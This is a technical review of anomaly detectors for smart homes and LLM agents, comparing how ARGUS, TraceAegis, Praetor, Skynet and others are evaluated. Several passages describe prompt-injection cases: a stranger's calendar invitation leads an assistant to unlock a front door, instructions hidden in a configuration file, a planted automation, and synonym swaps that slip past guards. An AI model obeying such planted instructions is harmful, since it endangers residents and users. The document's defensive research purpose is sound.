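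Scripted attacks are normal in this field because hardly anyone has recordings of real ones. *SmartBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models in smart homes, still creates its anomalies by editing normal logs, on the grounds that real ones are costly and difficult to collect at scale. The perfect recall of ARGUS is therefore good evidence that the network distinguishes these eight situations from everyday life in these homes, but much weaker evidence that it would detect an intruder who behaves differently.

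### One false alarm a day

Rieger and colleagues translate the false-positive rate into something a resident would notice. For their busy home with 3,000 events a day, the calculation is

3,000 × 0.0003 = 0.9,

or about one false alarm a day. They consider this negligible compared with the notifications that people already receive on their phones.

Home 1 seems to have been busier than that. An appendix on the robustness of the threshold uses 652,720 events from Home 1, covering all available test days. If those are the 80 days of the main test, it produced about 8,200 events a day, and the rate of 0.03 percent comes to about 2.4 false alarms a day, or nearly 200 over the whole test. The dataset notes are inconsistent, giving 2,599,292 as both the count for Home 1 and the total for all five homes. If it is the total, Home 1 has about 1.45 million events. Another plot in the paper covers about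 175 days of Home 1, which also gives a little over 8,000 events a day.

False alarms probably do not arrive evenly either. An evening with guests might cause ten, followed by a week without any.

The comparison with other notifications is also too generous. A social network message requires no action, whereas the paper's own example of a sensible response to an alarm is to call the police when the lock opens in an empty home. About one false alarm a day adds up to some 330 a year, in a home that may never be attacked. ARGUS can show the latest event and a few preceding ones with each alarm, so a resident could often dismiss a false one within seconds. But people who dismiss hundreds of alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one too, which the low false-alarm rate was meant to prevent.

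### Tests by other researchers

The comparison by Xiao and colleagues also covered two public datasets, where ARGUS did better than in the volunteers' apartment. It caught 97 to 99 percent of actions that do not belong together, compared with 57 percent in the apartment, and 98 percent of flickering devices on both datasets. Timing anomalies remained difficult. On the two datasets, ARGUS caught 53 and 67 percent of actions at the wrong hour, and 65 and 73 percent of actions that lasted too long.

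These figures are well below the perfect recall that Rieger and colleagues report for their test homes, but they may not describe the full ARGUS system. Xiao and colleagues mention only its autoencoder, not its daily threshold, so they may have tested the autoencoder alone.

Other detectors have also done far worse in a competitor's test than in their own. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Behavior Feature Correlation for IoT Systems*, tested HAWatcher on 28 devices with a simulated resident. It caught 11 of 49 anomalies, while their own method caught 46. HAWatcher's recall was therefore 22 percent and its precision was 48 percent, compared with 94 and 98 percent in Fu and colleagues' home. However, Lu and colleagues' training data covered only three days, and Fu and colleagues had already found that HAWatcher raises many false alarms after such a short period.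 Lu and colleagues also concentrated on anomalies that link distant events, which they had designed their method to find. Results like these are best read as the lower end of a range, with the inventors' own results at the upper end.

### When the household changes

Rieger and colleagues suggest two ways to update the network when a household changes too much for it. Residents could mark false alarms on their phones, and ARGUS could retrain the network automatically once there are too many. Alternatively, ARGUS could continually make small adjustments to the network. They leave both ideas to future work and report no results for either. Marking alarms would also not reveal missed attacks, since those raise no alarm to mark.

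The moving threshold is only a limited help when routines change. If a new routine raises the daily maximum and keeps it there, a threshold with α = 0.8 covers 67 percent of the gap after five days and 89 percent after ten, so false alarms become less frequent. But the network still reconstructs the new routine badly. To be detected, an attack now has to score higher than the network's errors on normal activity, and many attacks may not.

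In *Semantic-aware Graph-guided Behavior Sequences Generation with Large Language Models for Smart Homes* (2025), Xu, Zhao and colleagues tested how such changes affect detectors. They divided three public datasets by season, time of activity and number of residents, then trained the detectors on winter, daytime or single-person data and tested them on spring, nighttime or multi-person data.

The same paper presents SmartGen, a system for retraining a detector before the household has produced any new data. A language model writes sequences of actions the residents might perform after the change. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) presented an earlier version, called IoTGen, in *Synthetic User Behavior Sequence Generation with Large Language Models for Smart Homes*, but gave no detection results.

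SmartGen works in four steps:

1. It cuts the old log into sequences wherever there is a long gap, but keeps related actions together, such as opening and closing a water valve.
2. It removes sequences that closely resemble others, which shortens the data by 64 percent on average.
3. It counts which actions most often follow one another, because the second step has erased this information. It passes the counts to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, along with the remaining sequences, a list of devices and a description of the old and new situations. The model then writes new sequences. When the season changes from winter to summer, for instance, heaters disappear from them and fans become more frequent.
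4. It discards sequences that an autoencoder reconstructs unusually badly, unless adding them to the training data does no harm.

Xu and colleagues then retrained a transformer autoencoder on the result and compared it with detectors that had not been retrained. They report recall and precision, from which the false-positive rate can be calculated if half of the test sequences were anomalies. This is very likely, because several detectors that flagged every anomaly had a precision of almost exactly 50 percent. The ranges below cover the three datasets, in percent.

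| Change | ARGUS: recall | ARGUS: normal sequences flagged | SmartGen: recall | SmartGen: normal sequences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter to spring | 78–94 | 82–96 | 99–100 | 15–31 |
| Day to night | 2–29 | 100 | 100 | 6–28 |
| One resident to several | 99–100 | 100 | 100 | 14–52 |

Without retraining, ARGUS flagged nearly everything after two of the three changes, so its high recall there doesn't show that it could tell anomalies from normal activity. It did even worse after the change from day to night, when it flagged all the normal sequences and missed most of the anomalies. This might happen if the anomalies resembled the old daytime routine, which the network had learned as normal.

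SmartGen's main result is an average improvement of 85.43 percent in anomaly detection, which matches the rise in average F1 score from 0.485 for a transformer autoencoder without retraining to 0.899 with SmartGen. A detector that raised an alarm at every sequence would score 0.667 on this test, and ARGUS averaged 0.46.

SmartGen is clearly better than doing nothing, but it still raises more false alarms than residents would accept. It flagged 6 percent of normal sequences in the best case and about half in the worst. The outcome can also depend on a handful of sequences. In one of the nine cases, the F1 score was zero with all 100 synthetic sequences and 0.79 after the filter removed 11 of them. Xu and colleagues did not compare SmartGen with retraining on real data from the new situation, so we don't know how much worse detection is with synthetic data.

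The test may be harsher than real life. Two of the datasets have the same labels and numbers of devices as those Xiao and colleagues used, which cover late February to late March. If they are the same recordings, "winter" and "spring" were only weeks apart, and it is odd that almost every normal sequence became unrecognisable in that time. The way the team prepared the data may have contributed. The two papers also share several authors, including Xu and Xiao, so both assessments of ARGUS come from one group that was presenting rival methods.

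SmartGen also requires someone to describe the change. Residents know when a lodger moves in or a night shift begins, but many routines shift without anyone noticing. Xu and colleagues also present synthetic data as a way to avoid collecting more private information, but each request to GPT-4o sends an outside company a record of what the residents used to do at home.

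## What counts as context for an AI agent's tool call

ARGUS checks an action against the states of the devices around it. Context can also make the same tool call right or wrong for an agent that answers emails or edits files, but much of that context is text. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang et al., 2026) divides an agent's context into two parts. The task-specific part belongs to the current session and includes the user's request, the conversation so far and the agent's earlier steps. The cross-task part persists between sessions and includes stored user preferences, summaries of past interactions, reference documents and the list of installed tools.

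### From a home to an agent

Most of what a smart-home detector uses has a counterpart for an agent:

| Part of the model | In a home | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A status update from a device | A tool call and its result |
| State | The latest value of every device | The state of the files, accounts and devices that the agent can reach |
| Window | The last 16 events in ARGUS | The recent trace |
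| Habits | A week or more of household activity | Earlier sessions of this user and this agent |
| People | Who is at home, asleep or awake | Whose account the agent uses, and what it is permitted to do |
| Purpose | Not recorded | The user's request |

The state of files and accounts is harder to get than the state of devices. Devices report their changes to Home Assistant, so ARGUS has a recent value for each one. A detector that reads only an agent's trace has no information about a file until the agent opens it.

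An agent's history also reflects both the user's habits and the language model's tendencies. If the provider replaces the model, the tool calls can change abruptly even if the user's requests stay the same.

A smart home's sensor log does not record what the resident wanted. When a resident presses a light switch, the log shows that the lamp came on but not why. An agent's user usually writes down what they want, so a detector could compare each action with that instruction instead of inferring the user's wishes from habits.

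### What can be counted and what has to be read

In the notation used earlier for the front door, the detector now has to estimate

p(tool, arguments | task, user, permissions, history).

The task is the user's request, and the history covers both the current trace and earlier sessions. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes agents in a similar way, with each action depending on the earlier actions, their results and the overall objective. If "context" stands for everything to the right of the bar, the probability splits into two factors:

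p(tool, arguments | context) = p(tool | context) × p(arguments | tool, context)

Suppose an office assistant has made 2,000 tool calls while summarising documents, and 20 of them sent an email. Then p(send email | summarising) is 0.01. If 19 of those emails went to colleagues and one to an outside address, p(outside address | send email, summarising) is 0.05. The probability that a tool call made while summarising sends an email to an outside address is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005.

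To get these numbers, someone had to sort the requests into types and the recipients into colleagues and outsiders. This sorting discards information, so an email that sends the payroll to the wrong colleague would look normal.

Tool names, user accounts, permissions, times, the lengths of results and arguments with a limited set of values are countable. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) reproduces a prompt from HomeBench, a collection of test instructions for smart-home assistants. The prompt describes a bedroom lamp as on, with a brightness of 65 on a scale from 0 to 100 and a colour given by three numbers, and then gives the user's request as free text. A detector could put the brightness into ten buckets, as ARGUS does with temperatures, but there is no equally simple way to divide up the request.

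Home Assistant checks the arguments of a tool call against a schema, which specifies the permitted types and values. A schema can rule out a brightness of 300, but it can require little more of a message than that it is text. Developers can also label whether a tool only reads data, can change or delete something, can safely run twice, or reaches outside Home Assistant. Unlabelled tools count as the least safe kind. A detector could use these labels even for a tool with hardly any past calls.

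Counting doesn't work for free text because the same request rarely occurs twice in the same words. One solution is to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The detector can then compare a new request with similar old ones. But "let the plumber in" and "don't let the plumber in" may have similar embeddings, although they call for opposite actions.

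### The plumber at two o'clock

In this invented example, the three-device home from the earlier calculation is empty on two afternoons while the resident is at work. An assistant can read the resident's calendar and unlock the front door.

On the first afternoon, the resident asks the assistant to check whether the plumber is due and, if so, to unlock the door. On the second, the resident only asks what is in the calendar. A stranger has sent an invitation whose title contains an instruction to unlock the front door, and the assistant unlocks it. Nassi and colleagues used the same method to open windows through Gemini.

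| | Plumber | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Presence, lock, temperature: first event | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 |
| Second event | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 |
| Third event, at 14:00 | 0.5, 1, 0.3 | 0.5, 1, 0.3 |
| User account | The resident's | The resident's |
| Permission to unlock | Yes | Yes |
| Tool calls | Read calendar, unlock front door | Read calendar, unlock front door |
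| Resident's request | Unlock the door if the plumber is due | List the appointments |
| Origin of the instruction to unlock | The resident | The sender of the invitation |

The device states match those of the earlier break-in, which had an anomaly score of 0.0213, so both afternoons get this score. No threshold can separate them. For example, the detector raises an alarm both times with a threshold of 0.01 and neither time with a threshold of 0.03. On a test of only such pairs, the AUROC would be 0.5, because a tie counts as half a correct ranking.

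The cases differ in who asked for the door to be unlocked. A more powerful model would not help if it received only the device states. A detector that counted tool names would also fail, because the agent makes the same two calls in the same order in each case.

Home Assistant records part of this information. According to its *State and state object* page, each change of state includes the identifier of the user who started it, if there was one, which distinguishes a person from an automation. But if the assistant acts through the resident's account, both unlockings would presumably have the resident's identifier.

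With each tool call, Home Assistant passes the tool details that identify the assistant, the language and the device on which the user started the conversation, but it does not pass the text of the request. Home Assistant (2025) still listed the raw text among these details. A detector that monitors tool calls today would have to get it from the conversation log.

The request alone may also not be enough. If the resident writes "deal with whatever is in my calendar for two o'clock", following an instruction in the calendar is part of the task. The agent may be right to follow an entry by the resident's partner, but it should not follow a stranger's invitation. The detector therefore needs a record of who wrote each piece of text the agent reads. *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes MCIP-Guardian, which records the sender, receiver, person concerned, type of information and the rule under which it was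 passed on. These are the elements of contextual integrity, the privacy theory that inspired ARGUS.

The source of an apparent command can be hard to identify even when the evidence is available. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models that process video or sound can distinguish a command from a television programme, a conversation or text on a screen. In 14 of the 17 filmed scenes that called for a decision, the correct response was not to carry out the proposed action. In the other three, it was to obey a genuine command or respond to a fall.

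The nine set-ups each carried out between zero and four of the 14 unwanted actions, but eight carried out none of the three necessary ones, and the ninth carried out only one. Rejecting every action would have been right in 14 of the 17 scenes, or 82 percent, and no set-up did better. The study illustrates why a low rate of unwanted actions is not enough, but with only 17 scenes and fairly small models, it is weak evidence of how the best current models would do.

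Language models can also perform poorly when the device states do contain the answer. In *SmartBench*, the best F1 score on context-dependent anomalies was 67.6 percent, achieved with Gemini 2.5. Newer models may do better.

### A short list of functions, or a shell

An agent is easier to monitor if it can do only a few clearly defined things. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, built such an agent for Home Assistant. They wanted it to manage automations as well as devices, but Home Assistant's built-in interface for language models excludes administrative tasks. They therefore wrote their own tools, each calling a function of Home Assistant's general programming interface.

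The agent needs a temporary access token for every tool, and the user can revoke a token at any time. The agent cannot reach the operating system or the network settings. The researchers connected a mixture of simulated and real devices, such as a smart light, and left out any whose failure could be serious. When they asked for information from restricted parts of the system, the agent tried and failed to get it with the tools it had.

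The restrictions held against a few direct requests. The study did not test prompt injection or an anomaly detector, so it doesn't show how well the restrictions or a detector would work against a deliberate attack.

Even this agent can produce free text with physical effects, since it wrote working automations in YAML, a text format for settings. Suppose a planted instruction made it write an automation that unlocks the front door whenever the house has been empty for an hour. The trace would contain a call that creates an automation, but no call that unlocks a door. When the lock opened days later, Home Assistant would record that no user had started the change. To catch this, a detector would have to interpret the automation when the agent wrote it, or connect the later unlocking to the session in which it was written.

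The available tools can also differ from home to home. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* explains that a household's own scripts become tools that the model can call directly. The tools can even change from one request to the next, so some may be absent from a detector's training data.

Agents also make mistakes without being attacked. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested six language models on HomeBench's hardest category, in which one request concerns several devices and some of the instructions are invalid. They scored the agents' commands against the correct ones, and the average F1 score ranged from 28 to 90 percent, depending on the model and how they used it. A log of such sessions would contain many commands that did not match the request, and a detector trained on it would learn some of these errors as normal behaviour.

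A shell, which runs text commands on a computer, removes most of the structure that makes the Home Assistant agent easy to monitor. If the agent does nearly everything through a tool called "run command", p(tool | context) is close to 1 whatever it does, so the tool's name carries almost no information. Any anomaly has to show up in the arguments, where the command might list the files in a folder, delete them or send an unlock request to Home Assistant.

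A browser poses a similar problem. Its tools may be "click", "type" and "open page", and the same "click" tool can close an advertisement or confirm a bank transfer. To tell these actions apart, the detector needs the content of the page as well as the position of the click.

### What tool names and sizes reveal

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much the text of tool calls helps a detector. The study concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, call Zavrak's detector MCPShield. *MCPShield* (2026) presents an unrelated system of the same name, a security layer that probes tools before an agent uses them.

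Zavrak represents each session as a graph, in which the points are tool calls and two kinds of line join them. One kind joins consecutive calls. The other joins two calls when text from the earlier call's result reappears in the later call's arguments, as when the agent reads an address in a file and then sends an email to it. The lines have no direction, so they do not show whether the agent read the file before or after sending the email.

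Zavrak compared two descriptions of each call:

- The metadata consist of the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of its arguments. A hash is a number computed from a text. Identical texts get the same hash, but similar texts get unrelated ones.
- The content consists of two embeddings, one for the arguments and one for the response. Each embedding has 384 numbers and covers at most the first 512 characters, so an instruction further down in a long email would be lost.

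Neither description includes the user's request. In the plumber example, the content-based detector might detect the odd wording of the invitation, but it could not check whether the resident had asked for the door to be unlocked.

The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks and 34 tools for calendars, files, web searches and the like. It contains 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, in which the attacker manipulates the arguments of tool calls, the responses or, in most cases, both. The second dataset, ATBench, has 502 benign and 497 attacked sessions with 2,084 tools. It has about twice as many tools as sessions, and a typical session contains only two or three calls, which leaves little data for learning how each tool is normally used.

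On RAS-Eval, a graph neural network, which combines information from connected points, reached an AUROC of 0.640 with the metadata and 0.917 with the content. Other neural networks scored between 0.891 and 0.902 on the content, including one that ignored the connections between calls. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored highest at 0.975, also without using the graph. The text therefore contributed far more to detection than the connections between calls did.

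Zavrak concludes that metadata are insufficient whatever the classifier, but reports metadata results only for graph networks. XGBoost might have done better than 0.640 with metadata. That figure is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.106 over three runs.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) found a similar drop on a different problem, detecting agents that cheat to score well on a task. Its detector's AUROC fell from 0.947 to 0.621 when it was given only tool calls and terminal output. But another monitor reached 0.917 on similarly reduced input, so the remaining information was evidently useful, even though the first detector depended heavily on the removed text.

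ATBench was harder, with a best AUROC of 0.784 from a random forest, another method based on decision trees. Zavrak attributes the lower score to the short sessions and subtler attacks. A third test combined both datasets with 832 additional benign sessions and gave an AUROC of 0.986. However, the additional sessions came from a source with no attacks, so a classifier could partly succeed by recognising where a session came from.

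RAS-Eval may offer a similar shortcut. All its attacked sessions come from one language model, glm-4-flash, while its benign sessions come from eight, so the detector may have learned to recognise glm-4-flash's writing style. Zavrak found that metadata did not reveal which model had produced a benign session, but this doesn't rule out clues in the text. RAS-Eval had too few benign sessions from glm-4-flash to repeat the test with that model alone.

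XGBoost's F1 score of 0.958 is also less impressive than it looks. About 86 percent of the sessions in RAS-Eval are attacks, so a detector that flagged every session would score 0.93. XGBoost's recall of 93 percent and false-positive rate of 7.1 percent are more informative.

The hardest attacks to detect were those that changed only the tool call's arguments and not the tool's response, which are also the most like a contextual attack. In one run, the graph network caught 87 percent of the attacks that changed both, but only 37 percent (21 of 57) of those that changed only the arguments. Replacing one file path with another barely changes the embedding, even though one file may be a holiday photo and the other a list of passwords.

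### Testing on tasks the detector has already met

Zavrak's most useful result for judging other studies concerns the division into training and test data. In a random split, sessions from the same task can end up in both. With separate tasks, all sessions from a task go into one or the other. The table compares the AUROC on RAS-Eval:

| Input | Separate tasks | Random split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
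| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 | 25.8 points |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 | 10.1 points |

RAS-Eval averages 47 attacked sessions per task. A random split puts most of them into the training data and some into the test data. The classifier can then recognise a combination of tool, arguments and response length from a training attack on the same task. Zavrak describes this as memorising tasks instead of detecting attacks.

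A random split makes a weak metadata-based detector look fairly good. The content-based detector's performance drops less on new tasks, which suggests that it learned something more general. But ATBench and the combined data have no shared set of tasks, so their results come from random splits and can't show how well a detector would handle a new task.

### Learning from benign sessions

Smart-home detectors such as ARGUS learn from benign data alone, while all of Zavrak's detectors use sessions labelled as benign or attacked. Zavrak also tested whether training first on benign sessions could reduce the number of labels needed. A network received two altered copies of each benign session, with some features hidden and some lines removed, and learned to give copies of the same session similar descriptions. Zavrak then trained it further on labelled sessions and compared it with a network that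 had skipped the first stage.

The first stage gave no reliable advantage. With 10 percent of the labels on RAS-Eval, the AUROC was 0.686 with it and 0.800 without it. With all the labels, the two networks were almost equal, at 0.939 and 0.944. The clearest gain was on ATBench with 1 percent of the labels, where the AUROC rose from 0.508 to 0.530, which is still close to guessing.

Unlike ARGUS, Zavrak's detectors can raise an alarm only after the agent has finished, because they need the complete graph of a session. Such an alarm is useful for an investigation, but in the plumber example it would come after the door was already open.

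The experiment does not rule out benign-only training for agents. RAS-Eval has only 605 benign sessions, spread over 80 tasks and eight language models, so it contains far less repetition than a week of household activity. Zavrak also added attack labels before every test. A fairer test of the smart-home approach would use an agent that repeats a few workflows and a detector that never receives an example of an attack.

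## Detectors that learn an agent's normal workflow

The detector in *TraceAegis* comes close to such a test. It learns only from benign traces, and the agents it monitors repeat a small number of workflows. One of these agents handles triage for a clinic. A patient describes symptoms, and the agent gives instructions for visiting the right departments.

### From a log of calls to a set of rules

The clinic agent first calls a tool that lists the permitted symptom keywords. It passes the matching keywords to a second tool, which recommends departments, and then fetches a checklist from each recommended department. Each of the 18 departments has its own checklist tool. The agent can also read and write files.

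TraceAegis builds its profile in four steps:

1. A gateway between the agent and its tools logs the order, arguments and result of every call. TraceAegis doesn't use the agent's prompts or reasoning, which may be confidential.
2. TraceAegis gives each tool a level. It starts from the earliest position the tool has in any trace and adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all traces. In the clinic, the keyword tool is on level 1, the recommendation tool on level 2 and the checklist tools on level 3. Tools on the same level can occur in any order, so it doesn't matter whether a patient gets the orthopaedic or the psychiatric checklist first.
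3. It splits each trace into "execution units" with one tool per level. A patient who needs both departments produces two units: keywords → recommendation → orthopaedics, and keywords → recommendation → psychiatry.
4. A language model turns each unit into a rule and merges rules that share the same sequence of tools. For example, "knee pain → orthopaedics" and "arm pain → orthopaedics" become "knee pain or arm pain → orthopaedics".

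TraceAegis splits every new trace the same way. The structural check raises an alarm if any unit did not occur in training. If every unit did, a language model performs the semantic check by comparing the patient's symptoms with the rule for each unit.

| Patient's complaint | Tool calls | Structural check | Semantic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle pain and psychological discomfort | Keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics, psychiatry | Pass | Pass |
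| Any | Orthopaedics before keywords | Fail | Not reached |
| Foot pain | Keywords, recommendation, ear, nose and throat | Pass | Fail |

The last row is a contextual anomaly, like the unlocking in the empty house. Fetching the ear, nose and throat checklist is an everyday action, but it is wrong for a patient with a sore foot.

Splitting the traces makes the rules simpler but discards information. Since TraceAegis checks each unit separately, an agent that fetched all 18 checklists for one patient would pass the structural check. The semantic check would have to catch this, but its prompt requires only one matching item per condition and has the language model tolerate extra items. That prevents false alarms when patients add irrelevant details, but an attacker may also have added the extra items.

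### Good results on two fixed workflows

The test data cover the clinic and a procurement agent that routes purchase requests by item, budget and purchase method. Each scenario has 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal traces. Half of the abnormal traces contain an unfamiliar sequence of calls, and the other half contain a familiar sequence that does not fit the case, such as a psychiatric referral for back pain.

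The paper's introduction gives F1 scores of 0.93 for the clinic and 0.96 for procurement, but its results table reverses them, with 0.965 for the clinic and 0.932 for procurement. The counts of detected anomalies support the table.

The paper doesn't state a false-positive rate, but one can be calculated from its other figures. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis caught 289 of the 300 abnormal clinic traces. Its precision was 96.7 percent, so ten of its 299 alarms were false. The reported accuracy is consistent with a test that included 300 benign traces, which gives a false-positive rate of about 3 percent (10/300). The same calculation gives 7 percent for procurement. The other 1,000 benign traces in each scenario were presumably used to build the profile.

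These rates depend heavily on the language model. With Gemma-3-27B, a smaller model, they rise to 36 percent for the clinic and 22 percent for procurement. They also depend on the levels. When the developers removed the levels but kept DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis flagged about 49 percent of the benign clinic traces. The language model then had to summarise long paths through several departments, and in one example it left the oncology visit out of the rule.

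In both scenarios, the right next step follows from a fixed table, such as the one that assigns symptoms to departments. A developer who has this table could check the agent's choices against it directly. A learned profile is more useful when nobody has written the table down.

The developers also tested TraceAegis in a technology company, on an agent that searches software for vulnerabilities. The agent gathers information, prepares it, analyses the code, verifies its findings by running the software, and writes a report. The red team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems, hid instructions in a configuration file that the agent would read. One attack made the agent write the report before it had verified anything. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 attacks on the sequence of steps, or 94.3 percent. The developers call this accuracy, but it is recall, and they give no count of false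 alarms. The attacks ran in a sandbox, so the test gives little evidence of how often TraceAegis would disturb the company's daily work.

### An automaton with guards on the arguments

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) presents Praetor, which can block a tool call before it runs. Praetor turns benign traces into an automaton, a set of states with permitted transitions between them. Each state consists of the latest tool called and up to three before it. The automaton resembles the Markov chain in Aegis+, but it tracks tool calls instead of device states and has a longer memory. Both systems treat a transition that never occurred in training as malicious. Praetor also deletes states from which it has observed fewer than three transitions, so it blocks some normal but rare behaviour.

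Dang gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a ticket, writes a summary and sends an email. A planted instruction tells it to skip the summary and email an attacker. Since no benign trace goes straight from reading a ticket to sending an email, Praetor blocks the call.

An attacker could avoid this by having the agent write the summary first. Praetor therefore also has guards, which check a call's arguments against those it observed at the same transition:

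- A number must lie within the observed range, widened by 5 percent at each end.
- A text must have an embedding close to the average embedding of the observed texts.
- A value from a limited set must match one of the observed values exactly. The same applies to sensitive texts such as file paths.

The guards on free text are the weakest. Attackers got past them in 18 percent of attempts by substituting synonyms, and Dang concludes that the exact lists for sensitive arguments must be the last line of defence.

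Dang tested Praetor with attacks from a public benchmark. In three structured scenarios (customer service, database administration and operating-system automation), attacks succeeded 79 percent of the time without a defence and 2.2 percent with Praetor. Aegis, a scanner that examines each call separately and is unrelated to the smart-home detector of the same name, let 12.8 percent succeed.

A plain list of permitted tools would have blocked some of these attacks. In the customer-service scenario, 42 percent of the multi-step attempts to steal data used a tool that was missing from the benign traces. The share was only 15 percent for the operating-system agent, which has 45 tools, compared with 15 for the customer-service agent. Stopping attacks on the operating-system agent depended mostly on the order of calls and the guards.

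A longer memory makes the automaton stricter. Dang wrote attacks that begin with three ordinary calls and end with a malicious one. All of them succeeded against Praetor with a memory of one earlier tool, 45 percent with two, and none with three. But a longer memory spreads the same traces over more states, so more states become too rare to keep. Blocked calls caused 2.0 percent of benign tasks to fail with a memory of three, 3.2 percent with four, and 7.1 percent with five.

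Praetor learned from 400 benign traces, and Dang held back 100 to measure false positives. The 2.0 percent false-positive rate therefore comes from two failed tasks, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2 and 7 percent. An operator can lower the rate over time by reviewing blocked calls and approving legitimate ones, which Praetor adds to the automaton overnight.

### A recurrent autoencoder that also reads the task

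The neural network in *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) is the most similar to ARGUS. It contains an autoencoder built from GRUs, the same kind of layer as in ARGUS, although Zavrak describes the network as rule-based. Its input is the sequence of an agent's steps, each converted to an embedding. The encoder compresses the whole sequence into 128 numbers.

Unlike ARGUS, Trajectory Guard also uses the user's task. Another part of the network converts the task into 128 numbers of its own. Training brings these close to the numbers for the matching sequence of steps and moves them away from those for other tasks. The network minimises

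L = L_contrastive + 0.5 × L_reconstruction,

where L_contrastive is large when a task is too close to the wrong steps or too far from the right ones, and L_reconstruction is the mean squared error, as in ARGUS.

Advani trained the network on 5,752 good traces and used GPT-5 to create anomalies by inserting one to three unsuitable steps into other good traces. One original trace lists requests to a telephone company, such as checking roaming charges and adding international calls. The altered version also includes a search for new apps to download. Advani used such anomalies to choose the threshold, so the method doesn't rely entirely on good traces.

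On test traces from two sources, the F1 scores were 0.88 and 0.94. The precision and recall imply false-positive rates of about 9 percent on the first source and 4 percent on the second. The F1 score fell from 0.96 on traces of two to five steps to 0.87 on traces of more than ten. Advani attributes this drop to representing every trace, whatever its length, with 128 numbers.

One of Advani's experiments bears on whether the smart-home method transfers to agents. The network had an F1 score of 0.75 when it was trained only to reconstruct sequences, as ARGUS is. It scored 0.82 when trained only to match steps to tasks, and 0.92 when trained to do both. Half the examples were anomalous, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.67. Reconstruction therefore helps, but on its own it is a weak detector here, even of steps as out of place as an app search in a request about roaming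 charges.

Trajectory Guard also caught 86 percent of the attacked traces in RAS-Eval, the main dataset in Zavrak's study. Advani did not test it on benign traces from RAS-Eval, although Zavrak's version has 605 of them. Without that test, we can't tell how many alarms the attacks caused and how many occurred because the traces came from an unfamiliar dataset.

### More than one kind of normal

An agent that does several jobs can have several normal patterns, and their average may not resemble any of them. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by storing 150 typical patterns. It represents a session as a graph. The points are steps such as plans, tool calls and messages, and the lines show the order of steps, the flow of data and any delegation of tasks between agents.

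Two neural networks convert the graph into a list of numbers. One uses descriptions of the steps, such as the tool and whether the call succeeded, and the other uses the shape of the graph. Skynet then groups the benign training sessions into 150 clusters. The anomaly score of a new session G is its squared distance from the nearest cluster centre:

S(G) = min over k of ‖z(G) − c_k‖²,

where z(G) is the list of numbers for the session and c_k is the centre of cluster k. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that less than 1 percent of the benign training sessions would exceed it. Unlike the threshold in ARGUS, it stays fixed.

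In one experiment, increasing the number of clusters from one to 150 raised the share of anomalies Skynet caught from 65.6 percent to 94.8 percent, at the same false-positive rate.

Skynet was trained on 4,494 benign sessions from simulated household chores, science experiments and online shopping. It flagged five of 562 held-out sessions from the same sources, a false-positive rate of 0.89 percent. The anomalies came from three other datasets. Skynet caught all 111 attacks in the first and all 200 ordinary failures in the second. In the third, ATBench, it caught 82.7 percent of 497 anomalies, but only 74 percent of those caused by indirect prompt injection.

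Skynet's false-positive rate is the lowest of any detector in this section, but the test may have been too easy. Most of the anomalies came from unfamiliar environments, so a detector could score well by recognising where a session came from. Zhang and colleagues used only the abnormal sessions from ATBench. Including its roughly 500 benign sessions would have shown whether Skynet accepts normal behaviour from a new source.

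The same study ran TraceAegis on these data. TraceAegis flagged 3.4 percent of the benign sessions, close to the rate implied by its own clinic test, but caught only 34.6 percent of the anomalies in ATBench. It is designed for one agent with a settled workflow, so it is poorly suited to a profile that combines chores, experiments and shopping. The result still shows how much its performance depends on the agent having a settled workflow.

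### Learning from damaged traces

Zhang and colleagues describe Skynet as trained only on benign sessions, but the training also uses artificially damaged copies of those sessions. In these copies, an action may belong to the wrong agent, a step may take its data from an unusual source, or a series of retries may go on for too long. The networks learn to place the copies far from the originals. Without the copies, recall fell about four points and the false-positive rate rose from 0.71 to 1.07 percent.

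Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rely entirely on this idea in *TrajAD*. They took traces of successfully completed tasks, altered one step in each, and had a language model continue from there as if the mistake were real. In some altered traces the agent fails at the task, in some it completes the task with needless detours, and in some it carries on when it should have stopped. The full set contains 63,484 traces, half of them altered and half original. They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to distinguish altered traces from originals and identify the step where the error began.

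TrajAD therefore learns what mistakes look like, whereas TraceAegis and Praetor learn what a particular agent usually does. TrajAD could therefore depend less on the agent having a settled workflow. When Liu and colleagues left all traces of simulated physical tasks out of the training data, TrajAD still reached an F1 score of 83.1 percent on those tasks, compared with 83.8 percent when the training data included them. Its success at finding the faulty step fell more, from 52.5 to 38.3 percent.

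TrajAD still makes too many mistakes to raise alarms without supervision. Over all tasks, its F1 score was 81.8 percent, and it misjudged about one trace in six. It found the exact error in 53.8 percent of cases, compared with 5.5 percent for the same language model without the training. The damaged traces may also contain an unintended clue. A language model wrote everything after the altered step, so a change of style could reveal that a trace is damaged and where the damage starts. Real attacks might not leave this clue, and Liu and colleagues did not test any real attacks.

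### Learning from attacks and tracing each argument

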